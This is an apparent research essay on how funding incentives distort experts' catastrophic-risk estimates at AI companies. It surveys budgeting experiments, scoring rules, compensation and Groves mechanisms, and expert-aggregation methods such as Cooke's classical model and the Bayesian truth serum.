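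Banks and railway promoters answer to shareholders, voters and bosses, which makes it hard to isolate how money affects their estimates. Accounting researchers have studied a simpler case, in which a participant plays a manager who knows what production will cost and reports a figure to an owner. The owner pays that figure without being able to check it, and the manager keeps the difference. If the true cost is $4.50 and the highest believable report is $6, the manager can keep $1.50 without risking punishment.

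Economic theory traditionally assumed that people would take as much money as they could get by misreporting. Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser found in 2001 that participants often gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly. Participants generally didn't lie more when lying paid more, but they lied more under a contract that gave them a smaller share of the profit.

Partly honest reports can still be useful. If every manager overstated their costs to claim a third of the money available, one with a cost of $4.50 would report $5, and an owner who knew this could work out the true cost from any report. But some people lie much more than others, and the owner can't tell who they are.

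Participants may also have held back because they disliked taking too much, rather than because they disliked lying. *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?* (2019) tests this with a game in which managers choose their own pay and report costs to an investor. In the first of two experiments, a preference for honesty had no detectable effect of its own.

The distinction matters for safety work because someone who avoids exaggerating only because they dislike greed may exaggerate freely when the money goes to a good cause. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that participants were less honest when colleagues shared the gain from a padded budget. The researchers had expected this because sharing makes a lie easier to justify. An engineer who overstates a risk to pay for a safeguard has an even better excuse, since the money may protect the public. Safety experts could therefore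 exaggerate more than the managers in these experiments, even if they are more conscientious.

The evidence on what makes people more honest is mixed:

- **Other people's honesty.** In *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, participants reported more truthfully when their peers were very honest. But *How does Peer Honesty Affect Focal Manager Honesty* found that showing managers one another's reports made them less honest, by changing their idea of what was acceptable. This happened even when they saw everyone's reports and not just the worst.
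- **Audits and pay.** *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* found no significant benefit from more effective audits. Stronger incentive pay made participants less truthful, which sits awkwardly with the 2001 finding that larger rewards generally didn't increase lying.
- **The power to refuse.** In another laboratory experiment, letting the person who paid for a budget reject it cut the padding by about half.

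A company that publishes its experts' estimates internally might therefore encourage exaggeration if the most inflated ones have won money.

### Pay that rewards an honest target

Researchers have also tried to remove the gain from lying. Workers who earn a bonus for beating a target have a reason to set it low. A *truth-inducing* pay scheme rewards them for setting a high target but takes money away if they miss it. For example, a worker might earn $2 for each unit in the target and $1 for each unit above it, but lose $3 for each unit below it. Someone who knows that they can make 10 units does best by saying so:

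| Target | Units made | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | $16 + $2 | $18 |
| 10 | 10 | $20 | $20 |
| 12 | 10 | $24 − $6 | $18 |

Chow, Cooper and Waller reported in 1988 that such a scheme reduced padding when workers knew more than their managers about what they could produce. In a separate study that year, Waller found that the scheme worked for risk-neutral participants but not for risk-averse ones. Young had found in 1985 that risk-averse people padded their targets more.

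To see why, suppose the worker is equally likely to make 8 or 12 units. A target of 8 pays $16 or $20, and a target of 12 pays $12 or $24. Both average $18, so a cautious worker chooses 8 to avoid the risk of earning only $12, even though the pay rule has removed the reward for lying.

### How closely these cases resemble catastrophic AI risk

The pay scheme works because somebody counts the units. No one can make a similar count to check estimates of an AI catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening. The other cases also had more to check estimates against than AI companies would have.

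| Estimate | Does anyone observe the outcome? | How soon? | Which figure helps the estimator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a transport project | Yes | Years later, on completion | Low |
| Bank's trading risk | Yes | Within days, though a pattern takes months | Low |
| Borrower's chance of default | Yes, across many loans | Within a year | Low |
| Cost in a budgeting experiment | The researcher does, but the owner often can't | At once | High |
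| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Only if it happens | Possibly never | High for a team seeking money, low for one awaiting a release |

The banks are the most troubling comparison. They had thousands of loans, quick results and professional supervisors, and their estimates of default rates were still too low for at least five years. For their safest loans, the estimates were only about a ninth of the actual rate. An AI company's managers would find it much harder to notice a similar bias in estimates of catastrophe, and the bias could also be larger because nobody can check those estimates by counting outcomes, as the banks could with defaults.

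In each of the other cases, the estimators all had a financial incentive to err in the same direction. Inside an AI company, the team that wants a safeguard has a reason to overstate the risk, like the managers who padded their budgets, and the team that wants a release has a reason to understate it, like the banks. A company can't correct both biases by scaling every estimate up or down, as a government can with railway forecasts. It also has no set of similar catastrophes to calculate the adjustment from. It might have enough cases of ransomware and other common harms, and it could start recording the cost of its own safeguards now.

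Plosser and Santos's method doesn't require data on outcomes. A company could put the same question about the same harm to people who gain from a high estimate, people who gain from a low one, and people who gain from neither. A consistent gap between the groups wouldn't reveal the true risk, but it would be a reason to suspect that their interests were affecting their answers. The gap could also arise because people with different jobs know different things.

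In Germany, the old estimates hardly changed once money depended on them, and the distortion appeared in the estimates for new loans. Experts at an AI company may also be reluctant to change a number they have already put on a familiar danger, so managers could be falsely reassured if those estimates stay steady after funding is tied to them. The first estimates of a new danger deserve more suspicion.

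## Can payment for accuracy cancel an expert's interest in the funding?

Railway promoters gained from a low forecast and lost little when the true cost came out. An AI company could try to avoid this problem by paying its experts for accuracy, so that a distorted estimate costs them money. This works well for experts who don't care what the company decides. It is much harder to design a payment for experts who do care, because it has to outweigh or offset whatever they gain from the decision.

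### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, and one of the simplest is the quadratic score. The company pays the expert

F − k × (x − r)²

where F is a fixed fee, r is the probability the expert reports, and x is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty weight, k, sets how much money an error costs. Suppose that k is $1,000 and the expert believes that the chance of harm is 1%. The table shows what the company would deduct from the fee for four possible reports.

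| Reported chance | Deduction if no harm happens | Deduction if the harm happens | Average deduction, if the true chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $10.00 |
| 1% | $0.10 | $980.10 | $9.90 |
| 2% | $0.40 | $960.40 | $10.00 |
| 6% | $3.60 | $883.60 | $12.40 |

The expert loses least by reporting 1%. The same is true for any belief p, because the average deduction is

k × p × (1 − p) + k × (r − p)²

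The expert can't change the first part. The second part is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so an expert who cares only about the payment reports p.

The table also shows how little a small lie costs. Someone who reports 2% instead of 1% expects to lose an extra ten cents.

### Adding an interest in the answer

Now suppose that the company divides its safety budget in proportion to the reported risks, and that the expert's team gets more money as r rises. If this is worth B × r to the expert, the best report is no longer p but

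p + B ÷ (2k)

If B is $100, each percentage point added to the reported risk is worth $1 to the expert. If k is also set at $1,000, the expert adds five points and reports a 1% risk as 6%. The expert gains $5 from the exaggeration and loses $2.50 of the payment for accuracy.

To hold the exaggeration to 0.1 percentage points, the company would have to raise k to $50,000, which is 500 times B. The same ratio applies to larger interests, so if each extra percentage point were worth $100 to the expert, k would have to be $5 million.

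Managers who knew B and k could instead subtract five points from every report. The expert wouldn't exaggerate more to compensate, as they would if exaggeration didn't reduce their pay, because each further point loses them more pay than the one before. But managers seldom know what the funding is worth to an expert.

A logarithmic scoring rule would help with rare harms. It pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened, so it treats 1% and 2% as very different answers. With B at $100, it can keep an expert who believes the risk is 1% from reporting more than 1.1% with a penalty of about $4,900 if the harm happens, compared with about $48,900 under the quadratic score. But an expert who reported 0% would owe an infinite amount if the harm happened, so a company would have to set a lowest permitted answer.

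### Boutilier's compensation rule

Many funding decisions are yes or no. Suppose a $3 million plan would save a company $10 million if criminals attack the company in a certain way this year, and nothing if they don't. The plan is worth funding if the chance of such an attack is above 30%. The expert who estimates that chance leads the team that would receive the money, and the plan's approval is worth $2,000 to the expert personally.

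This expert believes the chance of an attack is 25%. Even if the company uses a quadratic score with k at $10,000, reporting 31% costs the expert only $36 on average and brings in the $2,000. An expert who saw no chance of an attack would also report 31%, because the $961 cost of that lie is less than the $2,000 it brings in.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes a remedy called a *compensation rule*. The manager first works out what each possible decision is worth to the expert, which here is $2,000 for funding the plan and nothing for refusing it. The expert then gives an estimate, and the company decides as it normally would. The company pays the expert an ordinary accuracy score minus what its decision was worth to the expert.

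If the expert in the example reports 31%, they gain $2,000 from the plan, lose $2,000 in pay and lose another $36 for inaccuracy. Their best answer is again 25%.

The expert's stake may also depend on what happens later. A team that wins money to prepare for an attack looks wise if the attack comes and wasteful if it doesn't. The manager therefore needs to know the stake for each combination of decision and outcome, four in this case. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the expert's best policy is a proper score minus the expert's stake, so no scoring rule can remove the need to know the stake.

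The expert doesn't need to know the cut-off in advance, because the company can announce the score and promise to deduct whatever its decision turns out to be worth to the expert. Under an ordinary score, with no deduction, keeping the cut-off secret makes lying less attractive because the expert can't be sure which lie would change the decision. Some temptation remains, since the expert can guess where the cut-off probably is.

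Some experts would rather not take part, because they expect the company to fund the plan anyway and can keep their $2,000 by saying nothing. To make sure they never lose by taking part, the company can pay them $2,000 if it refuses the plan, instead of deducting $2,000 if it funds the plan, and add a payment based on their accuracy score. Boutilier points out that a company can also require its employees to make forecasts.

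Both versions might be awkward in practice. A company would either cut engineers' pay when it funded their safety work or give them a bonus when it rejected the work. If an AI system harmed someone, that person's lawyer could use the bonus against the company.

Compensation costs little when an expert's interests are close to the company's. An engineer who wants the company to fund a plan only if it is worth the money needs no compensation. Boutilier therefore advises decision-makers to look for experts whose interests are similar to their own or who have only a small stake in the decision.

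### When the manager knows the stake only roughly

A manager is unlikely to know that a plan is worth exactly $2,000 to someone. Boutilier calculates that if the manager can only place each stake within a range of width δ, an expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. This limit falls to δ if the manager always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle.

This also limits the size of the lie, since no one gains from a lie that costs more in accuracy than it brings in. With the quadratic score and the middle of each range, Boutilier's limit comes to

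largest misreport = √(δ ÷ k)

If the manager knows each stake to within a range of $1,000, and k is $10,000, an expert might still misreport by as much as 32 percentage points. Limiting the misreporting to one percentage point would require a k of $10 million.

A one-point lie does limited damage. It could lead the company to fund the plan when the true chance of an attack is 29%, spending $3 million to save an average of $2.9 million. Larger lies can cost more, but no lie changes the decision unless it moves the estimate across the cut-off. Boutilier suggests making the penalties steep near the cut-off and gentler elsewhere, which would reduce the cost of the scheme.

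An expert may not answer honestly if the company asks about their stake. An expert who wants the plan would understate how much they want it, so that the company deducts less. Boutilier reports preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a decision-maker who always picks the best option can't generally get honest answers about both the stake and the forecast.

Concern about the harm may be the hardest stake to value in dollars. Someone who thinks a safeguard could save thousands of lives might give up a year's salary to see it built. If a manager can't tell whether that person's stake is $2,000 or $200,000, Boutilier's limits allow almost any answer.

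### Forecasts about plans that never go ahead

Boutilier's rule also assumes that the company will eventually see the outcome, whatever it decides. That holds for the attack, because criminals will either attempt it or not. But managers often want a forecast of what a plan would achieve, and if they refuse the plan, they will have no outcome to score the forecast against.

Scoring only the forecast for the funded safeguard gives even a disinterested expert a reason to lie. Suppose a company can fund one of two safeguards and will choose the one the expert says is more likely to pass a test at the end of the year. The expert believes safeguard A has a 60% chance of passing and safeguard B has a 5% chance. The company scores the forecast for the safeguard it funds using the quadratic score, with k set at $10,000.

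| | Report for A | Report for B | Company funds | Expert's average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 5% | A | $2,400 |
| Dishonest | 0% | 5% | B | $475 |

The dishonest expert steers the company to B, the worse safeguard, by lying about A and telling the truth about B. Nobody can catch the lie because the company never tries A, and B's result is easy to predict because B is almost certain to fail. The expert saves $1,925 by doing this.

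The problem also affects markets in which experts earn money by improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by being honest, because the manager will hire B and B's figure is already correct. If the expert instead raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert earns money for correcting A's figure.

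### Letting chance make some decisions

One solution is to give every option some chance of going ahead. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can restore the incentive to forecast honestly. The company might fund the safeguard with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It then divides each score by its chance of funding that safeguard, so a score for the unlikely choice is multiplied by 20.

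The weights cancel out the odds, so the expert's average deduction is the same as if the company had tested both safeguards. Reporting 0% for safeguard A now adds $3,600 to that average, whichever safeguard the company prefers. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will work on every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

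To get honest forecasts for every option from a market of experts, the company has to choose what to fund partly at random. If it would never fund a certain plan, two experts who disagree only about that plan would always get the same score for the same report, so the score can't reward both for honesty. With a single expert, rules without randomness are possible only in rare cases.

A company can make bad choices rarer, but then it has to make the penalties larger. Suppose the better safeguard is worth $5 million more than the other, and k is still $10,000.

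| Chance of funding the worse safeguard | Company's average loss from doing so | Largest possible deduction from the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $10 million |

As the chance approaches zero, the largest payment grows without limit.

Leaving the decision to chance would be hard to defend when the possible harm is catastrophic. In the earlier example, a $3 million plan avoided about $404 million a year in expected losses once the company counted the damage to other people. Refusing that plan 1% of the time would cost about $4 million on average, more than the plan itself. Managers would also face great pressure to overrule the draw if it went against an important safeguard. Chen and colleagues concede that the threat to take a bad option may be "possibly noncredible", and experts who don't believe it will again forecast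 only for the plan they expect the company to fund. The method suits decisions where a wrong choice does little damage, such as which of two spam filters to try first.

The lottery may be avoidable. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a paper about lending, shows that a decision-maker can always take the best option if experts report at the same time without knowing what the others will say. To each expert, any option could still win, so every forecast might count. Colleagues in the same safety team may know one another's views too well for this to work.

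A company could also ask about something it will observe whether or not it funds the plan. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) recommends forecasting a proxy for the outcome, partly because random decisions make payments erratic. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) includes a rule that scores a recommendation by what it would have been worth, given an outcome the decision can't affect. In the cyberattack example, the company could credit an expert who recommended the plan with $7 million if criminals attacked and −$3 million if they didn't, even if it had refused the plan. To do this, the company would need to know how much the plan would have saved.

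### Paying a share of the result

The company could ask an expert which plan to fund and pay them a share of what the plan achieves, instead of scoring their forecasts. The expert then wants the best plan to go ahead, and the company can follow the recommendation every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when a company always follows a single expert's recommendation, every payment rule that makes honesty the expert's best strategy amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

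Selling the shares also reveals how good the expert thinks the plan is. Suppose each share pays $100 for every $1 million of net benefit. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, by $100 for each share the expert buys. An expert who expects a net benefit of $4 million values each share at $400 and stops buying when the price reaches that level.

| Shares bought | Total price | Expected payout | Expected profit |
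|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $800 | $600 |
| 4 | $800 | $1,600 | $800 |
| 6 | $1,800 | $2,400 | $600 |

Managers can see that the expert bought four shares and infer that they expect a benefit of $4 million.

The company can learn little through these payments beyond the average value of the recommended plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the expert can have a strict incentive to report that average honestly, but not the probability of a particular outcome. If the company also paid for accurate probabilities, the expert would have a reason to recommend plans with predictable results. This is a serious drawback for catastrophic risks, because managers may want to know how likely the worst outcome is as well as the average.

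*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) offers a partial solution. If managers know that the best plan beats every other by at least a certain margin, they can add a small accuracy payment that never exceeds that margin. For example, if recommending a worse plan would always cost the expert at least $1,000 of their share, an accuracy bonus of up to $900 could not make it worthwhile. But the managers would have to know the margin before they know which plan is best, and there is almost no margin when two plans are about equally good.

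Oesterheld and Conitzer also find that, in general, no expert should be able to profit when a project fails. That rules out letting sceptics bet against a plan, as traders can in an ordinary prediction market. An expert who could profit from failure would have a reason to recommend a plan likely to fail.

All of this assumes that the expert has no other interest in the decision. If they do, their share must outweigh that interest. Suppose a $3 million plan avoids only $2.5 million in expected losses, and its approval is worth $2,000 to the expert. They will recommend it unless their share of the $500,000 shortfall is more than $2,000, which means a share above 0.4%. Company stock is far too small an incentive, since a $3 million plan would change the value of the average Anthropic employee's holding by about $37.

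An expert with a 0.4% share in the plan's results would also bear 0.4% of the losses from a disaster. In the running example, $3 million cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million harm from 2% to 1.2%. The expert would pay $12,000 of the plan's cost and lose $2 million if the harm happened. Cutting the chance by 0.8 percentage points saves them $16,000 on average, which is more than they pay, so they rightly recommend the plan.

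But few experts could pay $2 million. If the company can collect only $100,000, the plan saves the expert an average of $800 and still costs them $12,000, so they do better by advising against a plan that the company ought to fund. Any employer would have to limit what an expert can lose, but that limit reduces the expert's expected loss from a rare disaster without reducing the certain cost to them of preventing it.

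### Dividing a budget among departments

The rules so far concern one expert or one decision, but a company usually has several departments asking for money from the same budget. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) presents a payment rule for this situation, and *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) discusses how a large firm could get its divisions to report accurately when it allocates funds. Under the Groves mechanism, each department keeps its own result and is also paid the results that headquarters expects from the other departments, minus a fixed charge. Since this adds up to the whole company's result, a department that lies to get more money bears the loss this causes the others.

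One version, which economists call the pivotal mechanism, charges each department for the benefit that the others lose because of its request. For example, suppose headquarters has $6 million to spend, and three departments have plans that would reduce losses in their own accounts.

| Department | Cost of plan | Loss avoided | Charge | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | $6 million | $9 million | $0 | $0 |
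| Billing | $3 million | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| Support | $3 million | $6 million | $4 million | $2 million |

Headquarters funds billing and support because together they avoid $11 million in losses, compared with $9 million for cloud. If billing had not applied, headquarters would have funded cloud, and the departments other than billing would have avoided $9 million in losses instead of the $6 million that support avoids. Billing is charged the difference, $3 million. Support is charged $4 million, which is cloud's $9 million minus the $5 million that billing avoids.

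None of the departments gains by lying. If cloud claims that its plan would avoid $12 million, it wins the budget but pays $11 million for a plan worth $9 million. If billing claims $8 million, its charge doesn't change, because the charge depends only on what the others report. If billing claims only $2 million, it loses the budget and the $2 million gain.

Ordinary profit sharing also gives departments a reason to care about the company's total. But according to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, it makes honesty a department's best choice only if the other departments are honest. Under the Groves mechanism, honesty is best whatever the others do. That result assumes that managers don't mind effort. Groves also points out that under profit sharing, one department's bad decisions reduce what every department receives.

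### Weaknesses of the Groves mechanism

Departments can defeat the mechanism by colluding. Suppose cloud's plan would really avoid $12 million in losses, so headquarters should fund it. Billing and support agree to claim $12 million each. Headquarters funds them both, and because each one's false claim makes the other's request appear harmless, neither pays any charge. The company avoids $11 million in losses instead of $12 million. According to *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Green and Laffont proved in 1979 that no Groves mechanism can prevent this, even if only two participants can collude.

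Colleagues who talk regularly can easily agree to collude. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, compared the two schemes in an experiment where participants could send one another anonymous messages. The Groves mechanism was better in theory, but profit sharing produced better results for headquarters. The messages helped participants coordinate and waste less of the budget under profit sharing, but led to stable collusion under the Groves mechanism.

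The payments also don't balance. In the example, billing and support pay $7 million of the $11 million they save, and headquarters can't base refunds on their reports without giving them a new reason to lie. If headquarters paid each department an amount equal to the others' results and left out the fixed charge, it would owe $22 million. Groves suggests that the payments could be "success indicators" instead of money, which wouldn't have to add up to any particular sum. A company could record them as points in a manager's performance review, but this would work only if managers cared about the points as much as the funding.

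A more basic problem for safety work is that someone has to measure the results. The example works because each department bears its own losses, so the value it reports is also what the plan is worth to it. A safety team doesn't bear the losses from a catastrophe. If it gets a budget of $3 million whether or not its safeguard works, the mechanism will make it report honestly how much it wants the budget, and managers will learn nothing about the risk. To avoid this, the company would have to credit each team with the harm it prevented, which the company usually can't observe.

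Groves also assumes that departments have separate information and that one department's plan doesn't affect another's results, but safeguards often overlap. If two teams build filters that stop the same attack, each can honestly claim to prevent the whole loss, although the second filter adds little.

A company can also rely less on what departments report. Alpcan (2018), in *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management*, notes that divisions may exaggerate or play down the benefits of security spending to win larger subsidies. In his model, the risk manager watches how much of their own money and staff time divisions put into security, rather than asking how much they value it, and adjusts the subsidies in response. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, have each division choose a price from a list and pay it for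 the resources it receives. Both methods make it expensive to ask for too much. But a division that spends its own money will still neglect harms to other divisions or the public unless the company subsidizes work to reduce them.

### What a company can collect from its staff

The formulas require penalties far larger than an employer could charge. If each extra percentage point is worth $100 to an expert, the company needs a k of $5 million to limit the exaggeration to 0.1 points. An honest expert who reported 1% would then owe $4.9 million if the harm happened. The company could pay the expert $5 million in advance so that the expert never lost money overall, but in most years it would spend almost $5 million on an estimate for a $3 million plan.

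A deferred bonus is more realistic. If the company holds back $50,000 and deducts any penalties from it, k can be at most $50,000, which is enough only if each extra point is worth no more than $1 to the expert. Experts may respond to the risk of losing money as well as to the average payment, as cautious workers did in the experiments on truth-inducing pay. Someone who could lose a $50,000 bonus by bad luck might adjust the estimate to reduce the possible loss.

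Even an affordable penalty has little effect if the event almost never happens. With k at $1,000, an expert who reports a 1% risk as 6% loses only $3.50 more than an honest one in a year without the harm, which should be 99 years out of 100. A 1% yearly risk has a 95% chance of not materialising in five years, so many experts will have left the company before anything tests their estimates.

If the company can't collect from people who have left, or if the catastrophe bankrupts it, the scoring rule encourages experts to understate the risk rather than overstate it. An expert who never has to pay when the harm happens can lose money only in years when it doesn't, and can avoid those losses by reporting a risk of zero.

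A company can still score its experts on common events. If an expert gives each of 200 separate minor harms a 1% chance, about two should happen, and a dozen would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. The company can also score forecasts of how many attacks criminals will attempt and how much the plans it funds will cost. A good record on those questions may be a reason to trust an expert's estimate of a catastrophe, but the expert could have been honest about the small harms and still exaggerate the catastrophic risk that would bring their team funding.

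## How can estimates be checked when the harm may never occur?

It is hard to tell from ten years without a catastrophe how likely one was. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a harm at 1% and another puts it at 3%. The company has a 90% chance of going ten years without the harm if the first expert is right, and a 74% chance if the second is. After ten years without the harm, a manager who began by thinking the experts equally likely to be right would give the lower figure only a 55% chance of being the true one. It would take about 144 years without the harm to raise that to 95%.

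Funding a mitigation plan makes the risk estimate behind it harder to check. Suppose a team claims that the risk is 3% a year and that its plan would cut it to 1%. A sceptic thinks that the risk was 1% all along and that the plan does nothing. Once the plan is in place, both expect a 1% chance of harm each year, so no number of years without harm can show who was right. The company could cancel the plan and wait, but it would then be accepting whatever risk the plan had removed.

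Managers can still check parts of an estimate, or the experts who made it. They can give the experts test questions, score their forecasts of nearer-term events, compare experts with one another, or let employees bet. These methods all work less well when the experts want the funding.

### Test questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's *classical model* is a method for combining expert judgements. Experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For example, an AI company might ask how many customer accounts criminals took over last quarter.

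For each question, experts typically give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst calculates two scores from these answers. *Statistical accuracy* measures how well the ranges fit the true answers. Roughly speaking, an expert with accurate 90% ranges should miss three or more answers out of ten about 7% of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000 times. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could capture every answer by giving very wide ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives high-scoring experts more weight and usually ignores anyone whose accuracy falls below a cut-off.

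In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 test questions. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reported that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test them.

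The weighted panels beat a simple average in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the panels. In a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the panels on the rest. The weighted panels then beat the simple average on the combined score in 26 studies. They were about twice as informative as the simple average but only about three-quarters as statistically accurate. A company worried about rare disasters might prefer the simple average, since too narrow a range may leave out the worst outcomes.

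The method gives the best performers more influence, which is dangerous if they want the mitigation funding. If a panel of three has weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, the top expert can raise the panel's estimate by 0.6 percentage points by adding one point to their own. With equal weights, the same exaggeration would add only 0.33 points. In a dozen of the 33 studies, the weighted result scored exactly the same as the best single expert, which suggests that this person had all the weight.

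The most widely used version of the method also gives experts more weight on questions where they give a narrow range. An expert could answer the test questions honestly, then give an inflated risk estimate with a narrow range, and the test would have increased that estimate's influence.

Managers could make this harder by choosing test questions that carry a similar temptation, such as how much a safeguard will cost while its team is still applying for funding. But experts who are honest about costs may not be honest about a catastrophe, and there may be too few questions to identify good experts. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post about spotting talented forecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from luck.

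### Forecasts of nearer events

Some catastrophes would have smaller precursors that happen more often. Suppose that one in every 50 break-ins to a company's most sensitive systems would lead to a catastrophe. A 1% yearly risk then implies about five break-ins over ten years, and a 3% risk implies about 15. Managers could judge which estimate was closer much more easily from the number of break-ins than from a decade without a catastrophe.

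This only works if the one-in-50 figure is right. If the company has five break-ins in ten years, an expert who wants to defend the 3% estimate can argue that three in 50 break-ins would lead to a catastrophe, rather than one. The company can count break-ins, but the expert can still exaggerate how likely each one is to lead to a catastrophe.

Tests can check some other parts of an estimate. In the earlier ransomware example, a plan cut attackers' chance of getting through one stage from 40% to 24%. The company could stage 200 attacks with the safeguard and 200 without it, which would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. It would then know how well the safeguard works, at least against its own testers.

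*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI systems with access to developers' code and research notes estimate the chance of various disasters, and that a high enough estimate trigger government oversight. Before relying on the systems, regulators would test how well they predict nearer and more frequent outcomes, such as security incidents, model release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models.

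Abaluck also wants each forecast to be as precise as a betting contract. One example concerns a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, after OpenAI releases a particular model without certain safeguards, with the model as a substantial cause. Precise wording would matter inside a company too, because a team whose budget depends on the number of "incidents" can find more by counting loosely.

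People who forecast near-term events accurately may not be better judges of catastrophic risks. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. It finds almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

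Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. A company that tested its experts on questions like these would tend to favour people who expect little to happen, even if they were wrong about catastrophes.

The forecasters did badly on questions about AI. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. But across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A company deciding whose AI forecasts to trust should therefore look at their record on AI, though even a good record may be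 little evidence that they can forecast catastrophes.

### Scoring experts against one another

Another approach is to pay experts according to how their answers compare with other people's. In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each expert answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Experts earn points for accurate predictions. They also earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted, using the formula

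log (actual share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. Suppose the panel predicts that 25% of experts will put a yearly risk above 1%, and 40% do. Each of those experts scores log (40 ÷ 25), or 0.47. If the panel predicted 75% for the other answer and 60% gave it, those experts score −0.22.

The rule encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is above 1% will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the panel does. To that expert, the honest answer therefore seems the most likely to turn out more common than the panel predicted.

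In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes using the truth serum as the payment rule for the compulsory disaster insurance scheme. Developers want low fees, which gives them a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests either making the payments for honesty large enough to outweigh that interest or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its competitors' fees, which seems to give it a reason to overstate the risk instead.

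Under the truth serum, experts do best by answering honestly only if they expect a large enough majority of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore make sure most of the people surveyed were independent. The government would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from running their own surveys beforehand. An AI company would find it hard to recruit that many independent experts.

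Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing. Lehmann (2024) reviewed the many methods proposed since Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into two groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly, your best strategy is to do the same.

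This method would let a company reward estimates of the risk both with and without a plan, though it will only observe what happens in one of the two cases. Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen forecasters estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under existing policies, and then under 13 alternatives. They used the differences to rank the policies. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method to judge ways of reducing risks to humanity.

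Karger and colleagues also tested the rule on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes, including the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for being close to the true answers, another for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a third by lottery. The table shows each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

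| How people could win the prize | Error in middle estimate | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the true answer | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Close to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who had to match the superforecasters were about as accurate in their middle estimates as people paid according to the true answers, and slightly less accurate across their whole range. But the superforecasters could win money for being right and had no reason to prefer one answer over another. The experiment therefore shows that people can be accurate when they try to match an honest panel, but it doesn't test a panel whose members all want to push the number in the same direction.

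### When the whole panel wants the same budget

Suppose a panel's experts earn a prize for agreeing with one another, and the safety budget grows with the risk they report. If they all believe the risk is 1% but want a larger budget, they can all report 6% and still earn the full prize. An expert who honestly reports 1% while the others report 6% loses money for disagreeing.

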